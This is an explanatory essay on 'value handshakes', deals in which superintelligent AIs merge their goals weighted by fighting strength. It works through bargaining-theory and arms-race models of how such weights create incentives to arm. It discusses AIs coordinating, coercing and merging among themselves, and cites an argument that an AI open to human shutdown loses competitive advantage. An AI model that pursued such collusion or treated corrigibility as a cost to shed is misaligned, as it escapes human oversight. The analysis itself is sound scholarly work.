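# Disagreement points and the incentive to arm before a value handshake

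## Value handshakes, merger weights and disagreement points

A value handshake is a hypothetical deal in which agents with different goals merge them into one shared objective instead of fighting. The agents are usually superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human. Each side would hand its resources to a common successor, or rewrite itself into one, and the successor would pursue both sets of goals. The parties have to settle how much weight each side's goals get. If the weights depend on who would win a fight, each side has a reason to arm before the talks begin, even if it never expects to fight. Arming here means spending resources on the capacity to seize, destroy or coerce. Economists and game theorists have studied a general form of this problem in bargaining theory since the 1950s.

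An early version of the idea appeared on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two corporations that want to do the same. Corporations that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows something the other does not. If they merge instead, they avoid some of these problems but incur agency costs, since the people who run the new firm have interests of their own. Two AIs could avoid most of these problems by building a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, checking during construction that it does so, and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.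 *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai 2019) later argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that does not, and would lose whatever competitive advantage merging brings.

The best-known statement of the idea is by the blogger Scott Alexander, in an essay that LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, quotes on its page about value handshakes. In his example, humans make an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy make one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, they have several reasons not to fight. Either might lose everything, a military buildup would use up resources that could have become paperclips, and the winner might emerge too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also be able to destroy the universe in a scorched-earth response. If both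 can predict who would win, the fight is unnecessary.

A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI could sign a peace treaty and take half the universe each, but Alexander thinks superintelligences that trust each other would prefer to merge. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of victory and the thumbtack AI 40%, they rewrite themselves into a child superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Some resources may suit paperclips better and others thumbtacks, and a merged agent can put each to its best use without trading. It also presents a united front to outsiders.

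Alexander would combine the values "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)". The wording is casual, and Alexander published the essay on April Fools' Day, which Issawiki's entry on it, *The Hour I First Believed*, attributes to plausible deniability. Still, the essay leaves open what the 60 and the 40 measure, and why the odds of a war should set them.

### The bargaining problem

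A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that has one picks the plan with the highest expected number. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change its choices. Different agents' utilities therefore have no common unit, and a utility of 5 for one agent can't be treated as equal to a utility of 5 for another.

When two such agents negotiate, the feasible set is the set of all payoff pairs they could bring about together, including by lottery. On its outer edge, the Pareto frontier, neither can gain unless the other loses. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they bargain from, usually what each side gets if talks fail. These definitions are standard. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses them for a stranger case than war, in which agents in unreachable parts of a large universe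 compromise without ever meeting.

If the alternative to a deal is a fight, the natural disagreement point is the pair of war payoffs, meaning what each party expects to get from fighting, net of the war's losses. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources, each values every unit equally, and a war would destroy 20 of them. If the winner takes the remaining 80 and the odds are 60 to 40, the war payoffs are 48 and 32. Agreement would preserve the other 20 units, which are the surplus, or what agreement yields beyond the sum of the disagreement payoffs.

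In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing a deal. Write x₁ and x₂ for what the parties get under a deal, and d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible deal that maximises the product of the two gains,

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂),

with neither party below its disagreement payoff. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The deal must lie on the Pareto frontier. Swapping the parties' names must not matter, and neither must rescaling either one's utilities. And if the parties lose some options they would not have chosen, their choice must stay the same. There is also a route to the rule that starts from actual haggling, which Treutlein reviews: two parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a small chance that talks collapse for good. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the deal they reach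 approaches Nash's.

The rule becomes very simple under transferable utility, the assumption that the parties can pay each other in a common unit, so that they can divide gains in any proportion. Each party then receives its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. If V is the total they have to divide,

x₁ = d₁ + (V − d₁ − d₂)/2.

In the war example, Nash's rule divides the savings from peace equally, so the first AI gets 48 + 10 = 58 units and the second gets 32 + 10 = 42. Alexander's rule divides the whole stock by the odds of victory, which would give them 60 and 40. A weighted form of the Nash rule raises the two gains to powers that represent bargaining strength. With powers of 0.6 and 0.4 and a disagreement point of zero for both AIs, it also gives exactly 60 and 40. Strength can therefore affect a bargain through the powers as well as through the disagreement point.

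### Weights and shares

A merger weight is the number that multiplies one party's utility function in the merged objective. An agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 maximises 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂. This form follows from a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If the merged agent ranks one plan at least as high as another whenever both original parties do, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Treutlein proves a related result for parties that keep their own resources and act separately. If their contributions add together and their options vary smoothly, they reach the Pareto frontier, where no party can gain without another losing, only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

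None of this fixes the weights, and a merger weight is not a share of resources. Let x be the fraction of the universe that goes to the first party's goal. If each side's utility is the logarithm of its own fraction, so that every doubling is worth the same, the merged agent maximises

0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x).

Setting the derivative 0.6/x − 0.4/(1 − x) to zero gives x = 0.6. The weights and the shares coincide.

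If utility is linear in resources, the obvious assumption for an AI that just wants as many paperclips as possible, the merged agent maximises 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), where x is the share of resources that goes to paperclips. This equals 0.4 + 0.2x, which is largest at x = 1, so paperclips get everything. The thumbtack AI would rather fight, because it had a 40% chance of winning a war and gets nothing from the merger. Alexander describes a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks, but weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce that mix only for certain utility functions.

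The party with the larger weight can even receive the smaller share of resources. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and either can spend on Alice's goal or on Bob's. Alice's utility is linear in the total spent on her goal. Bob's utility has diminishing returns, which apply separately to Alice's spending and his own, so the first unit Alice spends on his goal helps him more than the last unit he spends on it himself. Without a deal, each spends everything on their own goal, and the payoffs are 10 for Alice and about 3.16 for Bob. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which raises the payoffs to about 11.3 and 3.84. Bob's goal then receives about a quarter of all resources, yet the weights that make a merged agent choose this plan are roughly 0.34 for Alice and 0.66 for Bob.

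The weights also depend on the units in which each party states its utilities. If Alice's utilities are multiplied by ten, her weight relative to Bob's must fall to a tenth to describe the same deal. One proposed fix is to rescale every utility function to the same variance and add them with equal weights. In Treutlein's counterexample, each of two players does best by looking after themselves, whatever the other does, and both get 0 when they do so. Adding the rescaled utilities selects an outcome worth −1 to the first player and 3 to the second, which the first player would refuse. Treutlein prefers to choose a point on the frontier directly, using a bargaining rule that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, and then calculate the weights from that point.

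Some deals cannot be reached by maximizing any weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise, and another with the same threshold for staples. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, either by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each. A merged agent that adds the two utilities will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed and drop the other. The AI with the less promising goal can predict this and will refuse to merge.

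A lottery solves both this case and the linear one. The parties toss a weighted coin that both trust, then build an agent that serves only the winner. With a 60/40 coin, the thumbtack AI expects 40% of the universe. But the loser has a strong incentive to back out, so the agreement must bind both sides before the coin lands. A standard expected-utility maximiser also never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its results. Dai took this to mean that standard decision theory, which was developed for individuals, may be too narrow for agents that represent groups.

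Dai's message also describes how differing beliefs can prevent a merger. Two AIs find a safe whose contents each values at 3 utils (units of utility). Each attempt on the combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 utils in its best other use. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. Acting alone, each expects 2.7 utils from trying. A merged AI that averages their beliefs would give each guess only a 45% chance, expect 1.35 utils, and leave the safe shut, so the two will not merge. This problem doesn't arise in Alexander's scenario, which stipulates that both AIs know and agree on the odds of the war.

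### How the disagreement point picks the deal

Nash's rule takes the disagreement point as given, and the outcome depends heavily on it. A commenter on John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025) gave an example with two moral worldviews. The first cares about suffering everywhere in proportion to its amount, and the second cares mostly about what happens nearby. They must choose between option A, worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, and option B, worth 4 to the first and 6 to the second.

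| Disagreement point | Gains from A | Product | Gains from B | Product | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 and 10 | 20 | 4 and 6 | 24 | B |
| (−10,000, −2) | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 | A |

The top row uses the status quo as the disagreement point, and the bottom row uses the worst possible outcome. That outcome is a catastrophe for the worldview that counts all suffering and a minor loss for the local one. The choice changes from B to A, although the options and their values are the same in both rows.

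The choice flips because proportional changes in the two parties' gains determine whether the product rises or falls. From a zero default, moving from A to B doubles the first party's gain and cuts the second's by 40%, so the product rises. From the catastrophic default, the same move increases the first party's gain by only 0.02% and cuts the second's by a third, so the product falls and the first party, which has far more to lose, gets A, the option it likes less.

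The commenter had run into the same sensitivity when trying to divide a budget among worldviews. When the default let each worldview spend its own share as it liked, bargaining produced no compromise, because everyone preferred the default to any adjustment. A neutral default of zero did produce compromises, but many of the bargainers would rather have had their own share.

If the disagreement point is the outcome of a fight, each side can shift it in its favor by arming. A handshake based on the odds of war can therefore prevent the fighting without removing the incentive to prepare for it. In the earlier example, two AIs divide 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Suppose the first AI builds weapons that raise its chance of victory from 60% to 70%. Economists model this step with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's arms into its probability of winning. The first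 AI's war payoff rises from 48 to 56, its rival's falls from 32 to 24, and the Nash division shifts from 58 and 42 to 66 and 34. The first AI gains 8 units without a war, so it benefits from building the weapons if they take fewer than 8 units to build. The rival has the same incentive. If its own weapons bring the odds back to 60/40, the division returns to 58 and 42, and both sides have spent resources on arms. A party can also gain by preparing to destroy what its rival values, even if this harms itself. When both sides choose their fallbacks this way, the resulting disagreement point is called a threat point.

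There are four main responses to this problem. The simplest is to keep dividing by strength and accept that parties will arm. The second is to keep the bargain but change the division rule so that threats gain a party less or nothing. The third is to use a disagreement point that does not move when one party gains the power to harm the other. The philosopher David Gauthier's Lockean proviso, which forbids bettering one's own position by worsening another's, leads to such a baseline. The fourth is to merge, or at least sign an agreement, before anyone knows who is stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes the United States and China when each has an even chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of nearly all future resources. If both are risk-averse, there is some guaranteed split that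 both would prefer to the gamble.

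## The case for weighting a merger by fighting strength

An AI that expects 48 units from a war will turn down any deal worth less to it, even one that looks fair to an outsider. With the war payoffs of 48 and 32 from the earlier example, both AIs would accept an equal split of the 100 units. But if the first AI's chance of winning rises above 62.5%, its war payoff passes 50 and it will fight rather than accept half. A division based on the war payoffs avoids this problem because it adjusts the shares as the payoffs change.

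The main argument for letting strength set the terms is that the stronger side has no clear reason to accept less than it could take by fighting. A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI have no shared morality to appeal to and no court above them. Anyone who prefers a different rule has to explain why the stronger side would accept less, or who would make it do so. Weighting by strength also requires little of the parties, since each only has to work out what it would get by fighting.

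The argument narrows the range of possible deals but doesn't determine a single one. Any share for the first AI between 48 and 68 leaves both sides better off than a war would. Choosing a share within that range requires a theory of how the two sides would bargain, and writers who start from fighting strength disagree about which theory is right.

### Bargaining when either side can use force

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996), the political scientist Robert Powell modelled talks that either side can break off to try to take everything by force. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The party that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer or use force. If either uses force, the first party wins the whole pie with probability p and the second wins it with probability 1 − p, and the fighting harms both. Both know p, but neither knows how much fighting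 would harm the other, only how likely each possible amount of harm is.

Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it expects more from force than from the deal the two parties would reach if force were impossible. At most one party can be dissatisfied (provided both are patient enough), because fighting causes losses and so their expected gains from it add up to less than the whole pie. If neither is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten to fight, and they divide the pie as if force did not exist.

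If one party is dissatisfied, the other in effect makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the dissatisfied party either accepts it or fights. It never makes a serious counteroffer. To see why, suppose dissatisfied parties with various costs of fighting all chose to haggle. The other side would never offer more than the toughest of them, the one with the lowest cost, expects from war. Haggling would therefore gain the toughest nothing and waste time, so it would do better to fight at once. The same reasoning then applies to the next toughest, and so on.

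War can still break out, because the side making the offer doesn't know how much it must give. Suppose two parties would split a pie of 100 units equally without force. The first party has a 70% chance of winning a war, and its cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 25 units, so it expects between 45 and 65 units from war. The second party, which makes the offer, has a cost of 10, so it expects 20. Offering 65 would guarantee peace and leave the second party with 35. Offering 62.5 would leave it with 35.3 on average, even with a one-in-eight chance that the first party's cost is low enough for it to fight instead. The second party therefore offers 62.5. If the odds of winning were even, the first party would expect at most 45 from war, and the two would split the pie equally with no risk of war.

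The risk of war depends on the gap between the distribution of power, p, and the distribution of benefits without force, r. There is no risk while the gap is smaller than the lowest possible cost of fighting on either side. If both parties are risk-neutral, a wider gap never lowers the risk, though the risk can level off. In the example, it reaches one in eight when the first party's chance of winning is 57.5%, and stays there. Powell proved a similar result for parties with identical utility functions who would split the benefits equally without force, but found a counterexample in which risk-averse parties bargain from very unequal positions.

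Scholars of international relations had long argued over whether war is less likely when power is evenly balanced or when one side is clearly stronger. Of the statistical studies that Powell reviewed, one linked peace to an even balance, one linked it to a clear imbalance, and one found no significant relation. In Powell's model, war is least likely when the division of territory that the sides expect from fighting is close to the existing one. A state with an 80% chance of victory has no reason to attack if it already holds 80% of the land, but it may well have one if it holds only half.

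If a merger contract's shares were far from the balance of power, its signatories would be in the second situation for as long as either could still back out. But Powell's model doesn't support dividing everything in proportion to strength. If each side knows the other's costs, the dissatisfied party gets exactly what it would expect from war, and the other party keeps everything saved by avoiding it. Strength limits the bargain here, and has no effect when both parties are satisfied.

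The model also assumes that the parties agree on the odds. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities would find it hard to reach this kind of agreement, because AI capabilities are difficult to measure, people cannot easily interpret the systems' inner workings, and the two sides analyze information differently. Superintelligences might do better with one another, as Alexander assumes.

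### Deriving the whole division from the conflict

Under Nash's rule, the parties' strength sets the disagreement point, but they then divide the surplus as if they were equally strong. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, objected that nothing connects these two steps. They argued that the power that determines what each side would get in a conflict also shapes the bargaining, and should determine how the two sides divide the gains from avoiding conflict.

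In one example, two siblings inherit ten euros. If they went to court, legal fees would take seven euros, the sibling with the better lawyer would expect two, and the other would expect one. Any agreement must therefore give them at least those amounts, so they can settle that part immediately. Seven euros remain in dispute. If they fought over those, the stronger sibling would again expect twice as much as the weaker, so they can settle another part in the same ratio. Repeating this step shrinks the disputed sum towards zero, and the siblings end up with 6.67 and 3.33 euros. Nash's rule would instead give each of them half of the seven-euro surplus, for totals of 5.50 and 4.50.

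The formal version replaces the single disagreement point with a disagreement function, which gives the outcome of a conflict over any set of possible payoffs. Esteban and Sákovics then add the condition that removing an option must not change the agreement if at least one party would rather fight than accept that option. Removing all such options leaves a smaller set, and the outcome of a conflict over that set rules out further options. If a conflict always leaves something for at least one party, the process ends at a single efficient deal.

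Under transferable utility, and if the conflict works the same way at every scale, Esteban and Sákovics's rule divides everything in the ratio of the war payoffs. The two AIs with war payoffs of 48 and 32 would get 60 and 40 units. This is Alexander's division, and the rule provides an argument for it. The division also stays the same if war becomes more destructive. If a war would destroy 90 units instead of 20, the war payoffs would be 6 and 4. Nash's rule would then give 51 and 49, almost an equal split, while Esteban and Sákovics's rule would still give 60 and 40.

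The rule bases shares on war payoffs, which can differ from the odds of victory. In one model, each side chooses how much effort to put into the conflict, but the effectiveness of that effort is fixed. Suppose the stronger side's effort is one and a half times as effective as the other's, and the cost of effort rises with its cube. Both sides then choose the same effort, which costs each of them 8% of the prize. The odds of victory are 60 to 40, the war payoffs are 52% and 32% of the prize, and the agreed shares are about 62% and 38%. The stronger side's share exceeds its odds of victory because the same cost is a smaller proportion of its expected winnings.

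The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that a war leaves something to divide, since otherwise both war payoffs are zero and have no ratio. This excludes a conflict in which the loser can destroy everything. The second is that the parties will honor what they have already settled if they later fight over the rest. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes refrain from bombing civilians or using especially harmful weapons. This is weak evidence that two AIs could fight over the last tenth of their resources and leave the other nine tenths alone.

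### Starting from the natural distribution

*The Limits of Liberty*, by the economist James Buchanan (1975), takes the same starting point for a social contract. In the simplest case, a scarce good falls from the sky onto two people, A and B, in fixed amounts. There is no law or property, so each puts effort into taking the other's stock and guarding their own. Each adds effort until the extra goods would no longer be worth the extra effort. What they then hold is the natural distribution, an idea the economist Winston Bush had worked out formally. A and B can see that much of their effort is wasted, and both gain if they agree to limit it.

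Buchanan thought that any contract had to start from the natural distribution. People need identifiable holdings before they can trade or make promises about them, and without law only the struggle between them determines who holds what. In the natural distribution, A and B can each predict what they will have without an agreement, so each can judge whether an agreement would improve on it.

The main rival starting point, associated with the philosopher John Locke, lets everyone keep what they produce. In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan described a case in which B produces little but steals well. B is better off in anarchy than living only on what B produces, and will refuse to respect property until A hands over some goods. After that, both can gain from property rights. If one side is far stronger, the contract may amount to slavery, with the weak working for the strong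 in exchange for slightly more than they could secure in anarchy. Buchanan included this case because the theory was meant to cover people of very unequal power.

In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan denied that such a theory amounts to approval of its results, though readers can easily mistake it for that. He argued that any change has to begin from the rights that exist, but that saying so doesn't defend them. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that "Neither the state nor the savage is noble", a line quoted in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013). Esteban and Sákovics likewise set out to describe which agreements people can reach, and save moral judgment for the conditions they bargain from.

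These writers don't welcome threats either. Buchanan regarded effort spent on attack and defense as waste that a contract should end. Esteban and Sákovics count only what the parties would actually do if talks failed. They contrast this with Nash's 1953 model, in which an umpire forces both players to carry out their threats, so a player can gain from a threat it would rather not carry out.

### Built power and potential power

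The weights can be based on the power each party has built by the time of the talks, such as its weapons, defenses and positions, or on the power it could build. The second measure depends on how a conflict would turn out if both sides armed as much as was in their interest.

Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* describes a natural distribution that people must reach, by spending effort on attack and defense, before they can negotiate. But Buchanan also wrote that this distribution would influence the final settlement "whether or not this is ever actually realized". A numerical example in the next chapter relies on the idea that it need not be realized. In anarchy A would have 10 units and B would have 2. They disarm, which saves 10 units, and settle on 15 and 7. Later, A comes to believe that a return to anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. Although nobody has fought or built a weapon,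 A agrees to move to 13 and 9 because B might otherwise break the agreement.

The effort model of Esteban and Sákovics also measures potential power, since the parties choose their effort only after talks fail. Stockpiling weapons beforehand gains a party nothing unless it makes later effort more effective. Potential power is the more attractive measure for a value handshake, because if two superintelligences can both predict how an arms race between them would end, they can adopt the resulting weights without running the race.

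The argument from refusal, however, doesn't always support counting potential power. Suppose two AIs have equal factories, but the first has already built weapons and would have a 70% chance of winning a war today. After a year of full mobilization on both sides, the odds would be even, so weighting by potential power would give each AI 50 of the 100 units at stake. If a war would destroy 20 units, the first AI expects 56 from attacking now and will refuse 50. But if the second AI's defenses could hold out for that year, it expects 40 from a long war and will refuse the 34 that Nash's rule would give it at today's odds. For both AIs to accept the merger, the weights must reflect the power each could use before the war was decided, which may include forces that don't exist yet.

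Several objections apply to both versions. Gauthier replied to Buchanan that people have no reason to keep honoring gains won by coercion once the coercion stops, and that reply applies whether or not anyone had built the means to coerce. A party may also gain from threatening to destroy what a rival values, whether it has a doomsday weapon or is only able to build one. Commitments are a problem for both versions too. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), two AIs can commit before the talks to demands and to what they will do if the talks fail, and their beliefs about each other's commitments may be wrong. War payoffs then depend partly on commitments that each side made without knowing the other's, and the two may commit to demands that cannot both be met.

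If the parties weight the merger by potential power, they must agree on how a hypothetical arms race would go, because they can't inspect weapons that don't exist. A party can still raise its weight by building factories or computing capacity that it could later use for war, and this looks much like ordinary growth.

The resources lost to arming are mainly a problem for the version that counts built power. In Buchanan's example, A's advantage lasts only as long as A could win it again in anarchy. After that, the shares change. A merger, by contrast, fixes the weights permanently, so an AI that arms shortly beforehand keeps its larger weight even if its military lead would have lasted only a month.

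## What it costs when fighting strength sets the shares

How much of its resources an AI will put into weapons before merger talks depends on how much the weapons would add to its share and on what else it could do with those resources. Economists call this the choice between guns and butter. Each side divides its resources between arms and production. Arms produce nothing, but they change how the two sides divide the output.

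The economist Stergios Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, set out an order of events that many of these models share. Both sides choose their arms at the same time, and then each decides whether to fight or negotiate. If both negotiate, they divide the goods under the threat of war. They can make a binding deal about the goods but not about the arms, because nobody can enforce a limit on arms. If they settle, the result is an armed peace, in which they avoid the destruction of war but have already paid for the weapons.

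Parties have reasons to settle besides avoiding destruction. Most people dislike gambling with everything they own, and where returns diminish, a war leaves the winner with more land or material than it can use well and the loser with too little. Skaperdas notes that increasing returns discourage settlement. An AI that cares only about turning 60% of the universe into paperclips, as in Dai's example, may prefer a gamble on the whole universe to a certain half.

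### A model of arming before a merger

Suppose two AIs have 100 units of resources each. They spend g₁ and g₂ on arms and pool the rest, as they would in a merger, so the pool is

Y = 200 − g₁ − g₂.

If they fought, the first AI would win with probability p = g₁/(g₁ + g₂), and the winner would take the pool. The war would destroy a fraction δ of it first. The war payoffs are therefore (1 − δ)pY for the first AI and (1 − δ)(1 − p)Y for the second, and the surplus from a deal is δY, the part that a war would have destroyed. Under Nash's rule each AI receives its war payoff plus half the surplus. The first AI's share of the pool is

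s = (1 − δ)p + δ/2.

One more unit of arms has two effects on the first AI. It shrinks the pool by one unit, which costs the AI its share of that unit, s. It also raises the AI's chance of winning by g₂/(g₁ + g₂)², which is worth (1 − δ)Y times that amount. The AI keeps arming until the cost and the gain are equal:

(1 − δ)Y · g₂/(g₁ + g₂)² = s.

The two AIs are identical, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount g. Then p and s are both 1/2, the pool is 2(100 − g), and an extra unit of arms raises the chance of winning by 1/(4g). The condition becomes (1 − δ)(100 − g)/(2g) = 1/2, which gives

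g = 100(1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

Each AI spends 50 units on arms if a war would destroy nothing, 33.3 if it would destroy half the pool, and 9.1 if it would destroy nine tenths. After the deal, each has 50, 66.7 and 90.9 units left, respectively. If no AI had armed, each would have had 100.

Peace holds in every case, though if war destroys nothing, the two AIs are indifferent between fighting and settling. The loss comes entirely from arming, which at worst uses up half of everything they own. Neither gains from arming, because their weapons offset each other and the odds stay even.

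Arming falls as war becomes more destructive because Nash's rule splits the surplus equally, whatever arms each side has. The more a war would destroy, the larger the part of the pool that weapons can't affect. If the parties instead divided the whole pool by the odds of victory, as Alexander proposed, each would spend 50 units no matter how destructive the war. Pooling, however, encourages arming, because each side buys weapons with resources it would otherwise share with its rival.

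Skaperdas's version has no pooling. The two sides contest a fixed resource T and buy arms with separate funds. Under Nash's rule, each side spends (1 − δ)T/4 on arms. If T is 200 units, each spends 50, 25 and 5 in the three cases, so the general pattern doesn't depend on pooling.

Whether two sides that plan to settle arm less than two sides that plan to fight depends on the model. In the pooled model they do, because AIs that expected a war would spend 50 each at any level of destruction. In Skaperdas's version, they spend the same either way. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo (2017) did not fix the amount of destruction in advance, and found that two equal sides always put more into arms to guard a settlement than they would to fight. So two AIs that are certain they will merge peacefully may still arm as much as they would for a war, or more.

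### How much an advantage in arms is worth

The formula g₁/(g₁ + g₂) is a contest function, and the results depend on which one applies. A more general version, from the economist Gordon Tullock, is

p = g₁ᵐ/(g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ).

The number m measures decisiveness, or how much an advantage in arms improves a side's odds of winning. A side with twice its rival's arms wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 80% if m is 2. As m grows without limit, the larger force's chance of winning approaches 100%.

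In the pooled model, an extra unit of arms now raises the chance of winning by m/(4g) when both sides are equally armed. Each AI therefore spends

g = 100m(1 − δ)/(1 + m(1 − δ)).

| Units each AI spends on arms, out of 100 | War destroys nothing | War destroys half | War destroys nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| m = 1 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 9.1 |
| m = 2 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

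If m rises above 2/δ, this equilibrium disappears, and no fixed pair of equal arms levels is stable. Suppose m is 3 and a war would destroy nine tenths of the pool. Under the formula, each AI spends 23.1 units and ends up with 76.9. But an AI that spent nothing would still get half the surplus, worth 79.6, even with no chance of winning. If it disarms, its rival needs fewer weapons and cuts back too, which makes a small arsenal worth building again.

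Under Tullock's formula, total disarmament is never stable either, as Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed. If neither side has any arms, the first to buy a single weapon raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who led much of the early work on these models, thought this unrealistic, since countries do sometimes surrender or live in peace. The alternative is to make the odds depend on the difference between the two arsenals instead of their ratio:

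p = 1/(1 + exp(k(g₂ − g₁))),

where k does roughly the job of m. An unarmed side now keeps some chance of success. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side, and in equilibrium neither spends anything. If the prize is worth 400 to the first side and still 100 to the second, the first spends about 66 and the second gives up the struggle, but it still keeps about 7% of the prize.

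The pooled model's results depend heavily on the choice of formula. Suppose a war would destroy half the pool, neither AI has any arms, and the first considers acquiring 10 units. Under the ratio formula, it would be certain to win a war and would get 142.5 units from the deal instead of 100. Under the difference formula with k at 0.02, its chance of winning would rise only to 55% and it would get 99.7 units, so both it and its rival would do better to stay unarmed.

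Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference formula suits wars with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Alexander's two AIs know each other's odds, which fits the ratio formula. But they are also spread across galaxies, where a beaten side might be able to hide, and that fits the difference formula. Nobody knows what a war between superintelligences would be like, so the waste could be anything from nothing to more than half of what they own.

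### When one side starts out richer

Suppose the first AI begins with 140 units and the second with 60, the ratio formula applies with m at 1, and war would destroy nothing. Each AI still spends 50 units on arms, because the value of an extra weapon depends on the size of the pool and not on who contributed to it. That is 83% of the poorer AI's resources and 36% of the richer one's. They split the remaining 100 units equally. If war would destroy half the pool, each spends 33.3 units and receives 66.7, so the poorer AI ends up with more than the 60 it started with.

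*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this effect its name. In a power struggle, poorer contenders often improve their position because they have reason to put relatively more into fighting, even though one would expect the strong to grow stronger. Hirshleifer used the idea to explain, among other things, why political systems redistribute income from rich to poor.

The effect fades as conflict becomes more decisive. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains ground only when decisiveness is high enough, and the pooled model behaves the same way. If war destroys nothing and m is 2, the poorer AI spends all 60 of its units on arms, while the richer AI spends about 66 and gets 55% of what remains. At m = 4, the richer AI gets 71%, slightly more than the 70% of total resources it started with. That 71% is only 46 units, because the two AIs have spent most of their resources on arms.

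Weighting a merger by fighting strength rather than wealth can therefore favor the poorer AI. This depends on all resources being open to seizure, because anything the richer AI can put beyond its rival's reach is not contested.

If fighting is highly decisive, there may also be nobody left to merge with. In Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), a lasting struggle between independent parties is possible only if returns to fighting diminish strongly and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. But in Hausken's *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (2006), a struggle between groups whose members each decide how much to contribute can remain stable even when fighting is highly decisive. An AI whose copies all share one goal is probably closer to Hirshleifer's single actors than to Hausken's groups.

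Large differences in strength can also break the peace. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) models a dispute in which each side first invests in something like military hardware, then pays to use it only if war breaks out. When the sides expect to bargain, they invest similar amounts relative to their costs, even if one is much stronger. When they expect to fight, their investments differ much more, and the total can be lower. The stronger side's chance of winning is also higher than the share it would get by bargaining. If the gap in strength is large enough and the early investments matter enough, the stronger side does better by committing to fight before anyone has armed.

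Schaller and Skaperdas point out that every American war since the 1983 invasion of Grenada was against a far weaker opponent, though they don't claim that their mechanism explains those wars. The result depends on the stronger side committing itself in advance, because once both sides have armed and started negotiating, both prefer a settlement. For parties of similar strength, bargaining is better from the start.

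### Why a long future can favor war

In the models so far, the two sides arm once. But if they remain separate, they have to keep spending on arms to hold their positions. A war could end this spending, since a winner that has eliminated its rival no longer needs weapons. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) worked out when that saving makes war the better choice.

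In every period, two sides contest a prize Y and together spend E on arms. A war would destroy a fraction δ of the current period's prize and eliminate the loser. The winner would take the whole prize in every later period and spend nothing on arms. The discount factor β is the value today of one unit received a period from now, so a β close to 1 means that the parties care about the future almost as much as the present.

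War costs δY once and saves E in every later period. Those savings are worth βE/(1 − β) today. The sides therefore fight if

β > δY/(E + δY).

With a prize of 100, combined arms spending of 60 and a war that would destroy 30, the threshold for β is one third. If β is 0.9, the future savings on arms are worth 540 units, so war would be worthwhile even if it destroyed the whole current prize. Either side may pay the other to keep the peace in this model, but no payment helps, because arms spending leaves too little to share for both sides to do better than by fighting.

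This reverses a familiar result in game theory. In many repeated games, a long future supports cooperation because players can punish anyone who cheats, but a party that has been wiped out can't punish anyone. McBride and Skaperdas also tested their prediction in a laboratory, where subjects chose conflict 27% of the time in a single round and 66% of the time when each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another.

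Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas published a related model in 2000 with a fixed number of periods. In that model too, arming for leverage can keep the peace in the short run, but the lasting advantage from winning a war can undermine that peace later.

If the two AIs from the pooled model did not merge, and in every period each received 100 units and armed at the level calculated above, the threshold for β would equal δ. A war that would destroy half of one period's pool would then be worth fighting for any β above one half.

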